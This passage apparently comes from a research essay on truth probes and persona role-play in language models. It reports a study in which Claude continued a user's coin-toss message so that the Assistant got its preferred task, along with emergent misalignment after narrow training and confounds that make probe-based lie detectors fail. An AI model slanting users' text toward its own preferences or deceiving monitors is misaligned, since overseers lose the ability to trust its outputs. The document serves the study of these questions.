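Burns and colleagues' probes often did better than asking the model directly. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested several kinds of probe on new collections of statements, some limited to simple, uncontroversial ones. According to Schouten and colleagues, probes trained on one collection generally worked on the others. Marks and Tegmark also shifted the model's activations along the direction they had found, which made the model more likely to label a false statement true. This suggests the model uses that direction, or something close to it, when it labels statements true or false.

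Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler state the general claim in their paper's title, "Truth is Universal". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) cites their paper, among others, for the finding that a small set of directions in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones in many fields. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" and "The capital city of France is Rome" fall on opposite sides of the same boundary. This is a weaker claim than saying that a single direction separates them, and the set of directions can change when a statement contains a negation.

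### How a model could learn to mark truth

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true, so it is not obvious why its activations should separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

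They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event. About 2.1% of the events with definite labels were "certain-false". Among pairs of events from the same article, both were certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This is weak support, because the labels concern whether an event happened, not whether the article is accurate. For example, the sentence "The minister did not resign" may well be true, even though the resignation it mentions did not happen.

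Their synthetic experiment is more informative about the mechanism. Each training example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a proportion ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. No difference in style or source gives the false examples away. But a model that can tell from the first pair which kind of example it is reading will know how confidently to predict the last attribute. When the number of possible attributes is very large, this information reduces the average prediction error by

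H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

The gain is 1 bit if half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even that small gain was enough for a signal separating true from false examples to develop. With 99% true examples and 512 subjects, a one-layer model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. At that stage it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first pair. After about 7,500 batches, a probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the correct attribute after a false pair.

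Ravfogel and colleagues trace the signal to a comparison between the attribute the model has memorised for the first subject and the attribute it reads. These have opposite signs in the calculation, so they largely cancel if they match. The model then rescales its activations to a standard length. A match leaves smaller activations, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including the prediction of the next attribute. Before the rescaling, no linear probe could separate matching examples from non-matching ones.

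Small models trained on true pairs and false pairs of English sentences went through the same two phases, although each learned only one kind of fact. The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model, on sentences about which languages people speak. The correct word was about 4.5 times less likely when the prompt began with two false sentences than when it began with two true ones. Pushing the activations at one layer from the "false" average towards the "true" average tended to make the correct word more likely again.

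In the synthetic experiment, a "true" attribute is the one that usually appears with the subject in the training data. If nearly every document named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as false.

### Truth or something correlated with it

Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised the more general objection in 2023 that a probe may track something that merely correlates with truth in its training statements, such as whether people commonly believe them. Burns and colleagues' condition, that the probabilities a probe assigns to a statement and its negation should add up to 1, does not rule this out. If 80% of people accept a statement and the other 20% accept its negation, those proportions also add up to 1.

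Levinstein and Herrmann also repeated two earlier experiments, including the one by Burns and colleagues, and found that the probes failed on negated statements, even when the training data included negations. This is a serious failure, because "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is just as true as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". In the same year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any probe of the kind Burns proposed, there is an arbitrary different probe with exactly the same penalty. In their experiments, probes trained without labels failed to find the model's knowledge when another feature, such as the opinion of a person mentioned in the text, was more prominent than truth.

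Another way to test for a single direction is to calculate it separately from several kinds of question and compare the results. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this for five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using school science questions, school biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. For each set, they subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers. They then compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. No cosine exceeded about 0.31, and most were below 0.17. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models represent different kinds of correctness independently.

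Their own results for biology count against this conclusion. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions were nearly at right angles. Yet choosing biology answers with the science direction was about 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing the model's most probable answer. The science direction must therefore contain information about which biology answers are correct. The biology direction may have been a poor estimate, because the researchers had only 10 to 30 examples per subject. With thousands of dimensions, random errors can make two estimates of the same direction look almost unrelated.

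The results for misconceptions are harder to dismiss. In the three smallest models, the science direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while a direction calculated from TruthfulQA improved it by 38 to 45. We would expect this if the science direction partly tracks what people usually say. But the TruthfulQA direction may not be a purer signal for truth. Armstrong and colleagues describe it as separating well-calibrated answers from overconfident ones, and a cautious answer can be false.

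The format of an answer matters too. The researchers calculated the science direction from short answers, and it didn't help them choose among five longer answers that a model wrote. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer, although a perfect choice would have been right 46.7% of the time.

### How the surrounding text moves a statement

A statement's position along a truth direction should sometimes change with context. For example, someone who reads that four children are playing in some water should think it more likely that the children are wet. Schouten and colleagues tested whether probes respond correctly to premises like this one. They used two collections, one of school science questions and one of descriptions of pictures that the language models couldn't see. Each prompt called the premise "correct" or "incorrect", and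 the probe then gave the probability that a second statement, the hypothesis, was true.

Relevant premises moved the probability of the hypothesis in the right direction. For Llama2-7B, one probe gave the science hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 with no premise, 0.92 after a premise that supported them and 0.10 after one that contradicted them. Each of the four error scores below is the size of an unwanted change divided by the size of the change that the original premise caused when the prompt described it as correct, so a score of 1 means the two were equally large. The results are for the most accurate logistic regression probes, which learn their weights from labelled examples.

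| Score | Change to the premise | What counts as error | Science: probe trained without / with premises | Pictures: probe trained without / with premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | random characters replace it | any effect on the hypothesis | 1.04 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.57 |
| E2 | an unrelated premise replaces it | any effect on the hypothesis | 0.90 / 0.58 | 1.11 / 0.72 |
| E3 | the prompt calls it incorrect | an effect in the same direction as before | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
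| E4 | the prompt calls it incorrect | any difference from the original effect | 1.36 / 1.16 | 1.10 / 0.28 |

No model could score 0 on both E3 and E4, because they test opposite policies. E3 should be low if a model accepts what the prompt says, since it would stop treating a premise as support once the prompt labels it incorrect. A model that relies on its own view of the premise should ignore the label and get a low E4. On the science questions, Llama2-7B was closer to the first policy. Post-training seemed to make another model, OLMo-7B, more likely to accept what the prompt said.

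E1 and E2 cannot be justified in this way. For probes trained without premises, a string of random characters shifted the hypothesis's score about as much as the relevant premise did. This may be partly because the probes had not been trained on activations from statements that followed a premise. Training with premises roughly halved E1, but the remaining error was still large, at about half the effect of the relevant premise.

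Schouten and colleagues looked for a layer at which a probe was better than chance but unaffected by the premises, and there did not seem to be one. They therefore found no sign of a stored judgement of truth that stays the same whatever the prompt contains. When they moved the activations of the premises towards "false" in Llama2-13B, hypotheses that the premises supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that the premises contradicted became more probable. The direction along which they moved the activations therefore seems to affect how the model draws conclusions, although it may be only one of several influences.

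*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 open models with statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some were fictional, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others were synthetic and contained names the models had probably never encountered, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers trained a probe to separate factually true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of fictional or synthetic statements as true, trained a new probe, and counted the factually true statements the first probe had accepted and the second rejected.

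These retractions were rare: under 2% for the locations of cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for definitions of words. In a second experiment, the researchers put 100 of the relabelled statements into the prompt and asked the model itself whether a real truth was true, false or neither. For cities, the median model retracted 51 to 53% of the truths it had previously accepted when the prompt contained synthetic statements, and 17 to 27% when it contained fictional ones.

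The two experiments are hard to compare because relabelling changes only the probe, while the prompts change the language model's activations. The low rates under relabelling show that a linear rule can separate true and false statements about real things whichever side it puts the invented statements on, but they don't show that the model's judgements are stable. The prompting results have other problems. After 100 statements about places that don't exist, a model might answer as if the question were about an imaginary world, and Dies and colleagues counted "neither" as a retraction. Many of the retracted statements also contained obscure terms or ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as in Peru.

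### The actual world and the situation in the text

The picture descriptions show that a probe can succeed without measuring truth about the actual world. "The children are wet" is true of the picture in the prompt, whether or not any such children exist.

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas studied how two early models, BART and T5, represent situations described in text. The researchers represented a text as the set of situations it leaves open, much as Hintikka and Stalnaker represent a person's beliefs. Each statement about the situation is then true, false or unknown. For example, "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes it false that an apple is in the chest, even though the sentence doesn't mention apples.

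In one test, a text listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A probe recovered the final contents of 75 to 76% of the beakers from the language model's activations, compared with 63% for a rule that assumed nothing had changed. In text adventure games, the probe was completely right about 95 to 97% of the objects and pairs of objects, compared with 82% for a method that did not use the language model. The probe got every detail of a scene right in only 8 to 14% of the beaker scenes and 49 to 54% of the game scenes.

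Andreas also describes an experiment in which researchers combined activations from two texts about the beakers. They took the activations for the first beaker from a text in which it ended up empty, and those for the second beaker from a text in which the second ended up empty. Given the combined activations, the model tended to continue with instructions that made sense if both beakers were empty, although neither text described that situation. The activations for each beaker therefore influenced what the model wrote. Andreas accepts, however, that they may be a collection of what the text has said about each object and what that implies, not a simulation of the scene.

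Much larger models may also keep information about each object separately. The 2026 paper *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examines prompts that describe objects in several boxes. Its probes of Llama-3.1-70B did not find a consistent record of the whole scene in the activations at the last word. This counts against a single summary that the model uses to answer, but it doesn't rule out a world model, because the information could be spread over earlier words.

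Models' answers about a described situation can also become wrong when its details change. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues asked models yes/no questions about short conversations and then changed details, such as which fruit someone had left in the garage. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered correctly for 79% of the original conversations, but for only 49% did it answer correctly on the original and every altered version. Some of the other models had a strong bias towards one answer, so not every error reflects a mistaken picture of the conversation.

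*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes probes designed to recover whole propositions from a model's activations. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", for example, the probes should recover who has which job, not just which names and jobs appear. The probes learned from simple templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They remained accurate in three situations where the models' answers did not fit the text, including when gender bias affected the answers. Feng and colleagues infer that models often represent a text correctly but fail to use that representation when they answer.

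When a model answers wrongly, its internal representation is not always correct. Andreas mentions an older model, GPT-J, which treated a woman called Anita as a nurse whatever the text said about her work. The activations for her name also encoded "nurse", so the mistake was already in the representation, not just in the answer.

All these experiments concern what a text says, and Li and colleagues state that they did not test background knowledge. The two can conflict. If a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London, a correct record of the text contains London, while a correct record of the world contains Warsaw. A model needs both records to report what the text says and point out that it is wrong. To find out which record a probe tracks, researchers have to test it on statements that are true in the text but false in the world, and the reverse.

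### A common format and common content

Andreas notes that language models tend to represent both information about an object in a story and background knowledge about a famous person at the words that mention them. The same kind of probe can read both. He sees "some uniformity" in how models represent and combine the two, but it has limits. A linear rule recovers some relations well, such as a country's largest city, but not others, such as a company's chief executive, even though the models can name many chief executives.

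Representing information in the same way does not make it consistent. In one experiment that Andreas describes, researchers altered a model's activations for the name "Sundar Pichai" to replace the information that he ran Google with the information that he ran Apple. The model then wrote about him as an Apple executive. But the change did not affect the activations for "Google", so Andreas would expect the same model to name Pichai if someone asked who ran Google. A shared format would therefore not prevent the two pieces of information from conflicting, though the experiment doesn't show that the model's information was inconsistent before the researchers altered it.

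Likewise, several conflicting bodies of information could all use one truth direction. The three clerks at the railway enquiry line might all put a red cross beside a cancelled train. Someone who had learned what the cross meant could read all three timetables, but the timetables could still disagree about which trains were cancelled. A direction that separated true statements from false ones on every topic would show that the model has a common way of marking truth. The single-model hypothesis also requires the model to mark the same statements as true whenever the interpretation and the circumstance of evaluation are the same.

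Conversely, a model might mark truth in science and truth in history along different directions and still have one consistent body of information about both. An atlas can likewise use different symbols on its political and geological maps without contradicting itself. The low cosines that Armstrong and colleagues report would therefore not refute the single-model hypothesis even if they were accurate.

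A better test of common content is to measure one statement along the same direction under different prompts. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" in a new chat and "Sydney" after a user has insisted on it. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" registers as true along that direction both times, the user has probably changed only the answer. If the reading changes too, the model may now be drawing on information that conflicts with what it used before, or the direction may track what the conversation has treated as true. Researchers have begun to make such comparisons with personas and long conversations.

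## Fiction, role-play and whose view an answer states

"Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" seems true, although Holmes never existed. In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), David Lewis proposed that people who say this leave out a prefix, "In the Sherlock Holmes stories". The sentence is true only with the prefix.

A persona's answers may work the same way. When an assistant playing a follower of Ptolemy says that the planet Mercury has orbited the Earth, it may be leaving out "According to Ptolemy". The answer would then be true, and would not contradict the assistant's default answer that Mercury has not orbited the Earth. Researchers have applied truth probes to models playing a role to test a separate question, whether the persona's answers and the default answers come from one body of information.

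### What is true in a story

Lewis explained the prefix in terms of possible worlds. The relevant worlds are those in which someone tells the story as known fact, not as fiction. Roughly, a claim is true in the story if it holds in the worlds of this kind that are most like the actual one. Conan Doyle never wrote that Holmes lived nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo Station, but on Lewis's account it is true in the stories:

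1. In every world where someone tells the stories as known fact, Holmes lives in Baker Street.
2. In the worlds of this kind that are most like ours, London's streets and stations are where they really are.
3. Baker Street is in fact nearer to Paddington, so in those worlds Holmes lives nearer to Paddington.

Facts about the real London fill the gaps in the Sherlock Holmes stories, so answering questions about Holmes requires only the ordinary map of the city and a record of what Conan Doyle added.

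Filling the gaps in a story with real facts sometimes gives an odd result. Holmes solves one case by concluding that a snake climbed a rope. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) recounts the objection that the snake, a Russell's viper, is not a constrictor and could not have done so. Lewis pointed out that nothing in the story guarantees that Holmes was right, so if real zoology fills the gap, Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis therefore offered another version, in which the common beliefs of the author's community fill the gaps. In that version, Holmes was right if people at the time generally believed that such a snake could climb a rope.

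Role-play usually calls for an answer based on common beliefs. If a user asks an assistant to play a doctor from 1850 and then asks what causes cholera, the doctor should not name a bacterium.

The prefix also limits what we can infer. Lewis noted that the real building at Holmes's address was a bank. It doesn't follow that Holmes lived in a bank, because one premise is about the stories and the other is about London. A language model would make the same kind of mistake if it combined Ptolemy's view that Mercury circles the Earth with the modern finding that its orbit takes 88 days, and concluded that Mercury circles the Earth every 88 days.

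A persona's answers may not carry the prefix at all. A critic who writes that Holmes lived in Baker Street is reporting on the stories, but Conan Doyle was telling them. Lewis (1983) observes in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* that a storyteller normally purports to be telling the truth about things he knows. An assistant playing a role seems closer to the storyteller. If asked for reasons, a historian reporting on Ptolemy would cite Ptolemy's book, while an actor playing a Ptolemaic astronomer would point to the sky. On this interpretation, "Mercury has orbited the Earth" is simply false, but nobody has sincerely asserted it.

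On either interpretation, a model can answer yes as the persona and no by default without contradicting itself. But both interpretations depend on the instruction to adopt the persona, which doesn't appear in the answer, so someone who sees only the answer will read a false statement.

### One author and many characters

Some researchers think everything a language model writes is the speech of some character. In 2022 Jacob Andreas described language models as models of the agents who produce text, since inferring what a document's author believes and wants makes it easier to predict how the document continues. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should understand chatbots as playing roles rather than attribute human-like minds to them. Marks and colleagues cite both as predecessors of what they call the persona selection model.

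On their account, post-training mainly determines which of the characters learned in pre-training becomes the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give such a reply. This explains why, for example, a model trained to use archaic bird names also claimed that the United States had 38 states. People who use those names are more likely to be living in the nineteenth century, so the training made the Assistant more like such a person.

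The account also distinguishes what an author knows from what a character says. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too. A language model's false answer could have either explanation.

The persona selection model is compatible with the single-model hypothesis but doesn't imply it. One author can write many characters from a single stock of facts, as the historian does when answering as Ptolemy would. But a network might have learned how Ptolemaic astronomers talk from old books without connecting any of it to what it learned from modern ones. It would then have two fragments of knowledge, one for each character.

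Even if the Assistant is a character too, we should judge its ordinary answers against the actual world. They don't need a prefix such as "According to the Assistant", which would make them claims about a character rather than the world, because developers train the Assistant to be accurate and people consult it to find things out. Similarly, a newspaper may publish its gardening column under the name of an invented gardener. The newspaper offers the column as true and readers use it that way, so those who lose their tomatoes by following his advice can still complain that it was wrong.

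### A conversation that reverses the readings

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a long role-play changes the readings of a truth probe. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B. They supplied both possible answers to each yes/no question and trained their probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no". They then subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one and added up the differences over all the questions to get a margin. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scored the wrong answers as truer than the right ones.

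A simple prompt made the margin negative. The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and included two questions with reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed even for basic science, so it might have been tracking which answer fit the prompt rather than which was true. For their main experiments, the researchers therefore trained the probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, to find a direction that worked in both cases.

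They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written, as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which are centres of energy in some Indian traditions, and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's readings for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, they reversed. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

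| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The figures for consciousness are hard to interpret because people disagree about the right answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" The figures for chakras are clearer. They show that a model completely reversed its answers on that one topic while still answering 95% of general questions correctly.

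Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was playing a role and that its knowledge had not changed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. When the researchers added one more exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the readings moved much of the way back. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the readings. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model had more effect, but still much less than the conversations. False or fanciful text is therefore not enough to reverse the readings, and the effect is stronger when the model appears to have made the claims itself.

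These results are good evidence against a lasting change, especially since the weights stayed the same. They are weaker evidence against fragments, because taking one side of an argument could make a fragment available, and we would then expect fragments to switch quickly too.

### Historical characters on a scale from false to true

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes. In their main experiments, they had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters: ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they compared false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

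The researchers tried several ways of getting the model to play a character. They wrote a detailed prompt, put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life into the conversation without giving the name, or fine-tuned the model on 300 replies in character. The most thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a written account of the character's voice and outlook, and includes training on the model's descriptions of itself in the role. The model acted the part well with both the prompt and the fine-tuning, answering in character at least 98% of the time when the researchers asked who it was.

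To compare truth readings, they put the probe's scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score of the statement − average for false statements) ÷ (average for true statements − average for false statements).

The average false statement is therefore at 0 on the scale, and the average true one is at 1. Suppose the probe's raw scores average −4 for false statements and 6 for true ones. A claim about the aether with a raw score of 0 is then at 0.40 on the scale. If its raw score is 0.5 after fine-tuning, it is at 0.45, and its "lift" is +0.05.

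Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on replies in character, and it learned to talk like Darwin. But claims that the character would have believed moved, on average, only a twentieth of the way from false to true. With Open Character Training, this lift was +0.124.

The researchers compared these changes with emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. In earlier work by others, models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, and its truth readings rose by 0.28 for statements unrelated to medicine that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. Readings for neutral statements hardly moved. The +0.05 and the +0.28 therefore come from different kinds of statement, and emergent misalignment did not raise the truth readings of falsehoods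 in general.

Role-play did have one selective effect on the readings. A persona prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including true ones, but the scores of claims the character would have believed fell the least. In one layer, these fell by 0.91, while the scores of falsehoods the character would have rejected fell by 1.88. In a deeper layer, where the probe worked better on chat-format text, the difference between the two kinds of claim was 0.86 for the prompt and 0.93 for fine-tuning, and it favoured the believed claims for all 15 characters.

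These differences are in the probe's raw units, which makes them look large beside a lift of +0.05. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference after fine-tuning was only about 0.08 in one layer. Part of the effect may also have little to do with the particular character. With Llama, 32 facts about a character's life produced a difference of 0.88, while facts from the other characters' lives produced 0.67.

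Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held to the false claims. They made each model assert a claim and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, which can help show whether a model is using the information in the claim or only repeating its wording.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
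|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on replies in character | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models often stayed in character while withdrawing the claim, so they had not simply stopped role-playing. Truth readings and behaviour don't always change together. After Open Character Training, the model relied on the character's false beliefs much more, although its truth readings had changed less than under emergent misalignment.

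Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the network already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the network's view of the world. But Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a change of character too, in which the training makes the Assistant more like someone who would give harmful advice. The two explanations are compatible if truth readings follow the Assistant's own view, since playing Darwin leaves that view almost unchanged while emergent misalignment changes the Assistant. The chakra conversation doesn't fit this explanation, unless the readings in that experiment measured something other than truth.

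### True and false answers under one persona

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what else a probe might be measuring. They collected 8,916 answers from two Google models and one Meta model. The models played 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a Ptolemaic astronomer. One question for the astronomer was whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. Each model also answered every question as a helpful assistant.

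The study defines honesty by the assistant persona's default belief. The researchers asked the persona each question five times and dropped questions where its answers did not match the facts. They counted any answer that contradicted the default belief as a lie, even if it was exactly what the character would have said. This departs from the ordinary meaning of "lie", since an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying. They chose this definition because a false answer can mislead a user whatever produced it.

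Most of the older probes seemed to work at first, but they could have succeeded by recognising the prompt, because every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist said in one copy of the conversation that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government faked it.

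They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: a model trained to be honest usually finds true answers more probable. In this test, the prompt contains a quiz that gives points for wrong answers, and almost all the earlier answers are wrong, so the model comes to expect another wrong one.
- Persona belief: the character the model is playing usually believes what is true. Here the prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but it leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
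- Compliance: an honest answer usually follows the instructions. In this test, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer, 13, is in round brackets, while a wrong one, 11, is in square brackets.

The table gives the AUROC of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
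|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Plain statements plus wrong answers given on instruction (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

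The new probe in the last row learned from simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. It also learned from prompts such as "No matter the question, always answer with No", followed by a question whose right answer was yes. Obeying the prompt meant answering falsely, so the probe could not succeed by detecting whether an answer obeyed the prompt. These extra examples made most of the difference, since a very similar probe trained without them scored 0.885 under the same persona prompt.

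While Llama was under instructions to be a Ptolemaic astronomer, its activations still separated the modern answers from the ancient ones almost perfectly. But the answers also differed in style, because the assistant persona had written the modern, true ones, in phrases such as "expert consensus", and the character had written the ancient, false ones. A probe could have used that difference to tell them apart. The new probe had little opportunity to learn about style, since its training statements were short and uniform, but the test doesn't rule out that style helped it.

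The three confounds don't fully explain why the older probes failed. The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt had the worst compliance score in the table, yet it scored 0.901 under the persona prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 under the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounds they haven't identified.

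### Whether confounds explain the chakra reversal

The three studies differ in ways that could account for their different results:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | a conversation of several turns | a prompt, examples or training | a short prompt |
| Where the probe reads | at the answer "yes" or "no" | at the last word of a statement in the user's turn | at the marker that ends the assistant's turn |
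| Wrong answers on instruction in the probe's training | one fixed opposite-day prompt | none | an instruction matched to each question |
| Result during role-play | readings reverse on the topic | readings move little | new probe still ranks true answers higher |

Lampinen and colleagues included answers given under the opposite-day prompt in their probe's training. Under that prompt, a false answer is the obedient one and usually also the likelier one, since Gemma answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly. The probe therefore could not have relied on obedience or likelihood throughout, so neither easily explains the chakra reversal.

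Persona belief is a better candidate. The character in the chakra conversation presents its claims sincerely, whereas nobody believes the false answers on opposite day. A probe could stay accurate when the model is instructed to answer falsely and still track what a character appears to believe. However, the training data for von Klinski and colleagues' new probe included no characters with false beliefs either. On Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used, that probe scored 0.999 in the test with Nora and 0.900 with both answers under the same persona prompt. Training on instructed wrong answers can therefore produce a probe that stays accurate when a persona holds false beliefs, at least when the persona comes from a short prompt.

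The probe's position may matter as much. When von Klinski and colleagues moved a plain probe on Llama from the last word of the statement to the marker that ends the turn, its score under the persona prompt rose from 0.607 to 0.898. The probe in the chakra experiment read the activations at "yes" or "no", where the model may represent both whether the word is true and whether it fits the conversation.

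The confounds could therefore explain much of the reversal, but nobody has shown that they do. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and left long conversations to future research. The obvious experiment is to apply their probe to the chakra conversation, using only questions that Gemma answers correctly and consistently by default. If the probe still ranked the right answers higher, the conversation would have changed the model's answers but not its information about chakras. If the readings reversed again, the fragment hypothesis would have much stronger support, because a probe that still works under short persona prompts would have failed only after the model had seemingly argued for the false view at length.

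### Which entity holds the belief

In the sentence "The model believes that Mercury orbits the Sun", "the model" could mean the network (whose weights are the same in every chat), the conversation (one run of the network on one text), or the persona. The meaning of "single" depends on which of these has the belief.

If the network has the beliefs, "single" means that every character's answers come from one source, as in the single-model hypothesis. The yes answer in the Ptolemy example then only uses information about Ptolemy and doesn't express a belief. Attributing beliefs to the network makes the hypothesis testable, but Marks and colleagues doubt that doing so makes sense. They find it more reasonable to attribute beliefs to the characters, as we do with people in a novel.

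If each conversation has its own beliefs, two chats can disagree without inconsistency, just as two people can. A "single model of the world" then means only that the answers within one chat fit together. Gemma's answers after the chakra conversation would express that conversation's view and would not conflict with its answers elsewhere. But even one conversation may not have a single view, since in the scripted argument about consciousness the truth readings changed every time the other side spoke.

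If beliefs belong to the persona, one network can produce many personas with different beliefs. The Assistant and the Ptolemaic astronomer disagree about Mercury without either being inconsistent. Having a "single" model of the world then means that the same persona gives compatible answers in different chats, which is how von Klinski and colleagues use the term "default belief". Whether all the personas draw on one body of information is still a question about the network.

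The boundary between persona and network isn't always clear. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and one it strongly dislikes. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The base model typically gave the two results about the same probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's, and its beliefs might affect other characters' text in the same way.

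Sturgeon and colleagues credit the philosopher David Chalmers's paper "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025) with sharpening the distinction between merely playing a role and realising it. An actor on stage merely plays a doctor, but a trainee who starts by imitating doctors and ends up treating patients has realised the role. The fine-tuned Darwin seems to be merely playing, since it withdrew its false claims in most cases when questioned. The default Assistant has a better claim to have realised its role, because people rely on its answers and developers correct them against the facts.

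But if we may introduce a new persona whenever two answers conflict, no persona will ever contradict itself, just as an access table with a separate row for every prompt will fit any set of answers. For example, Llama 3.2 3B kept failing to give the right answer after a user had insisted on a wrong one. We could say that the Assistant changed its mind or that a more submissive persona replaced it. Researchers therefore have to identify the persona by something other than the disputed answer, such as an instruction in the prompt or the way the model describes itself.
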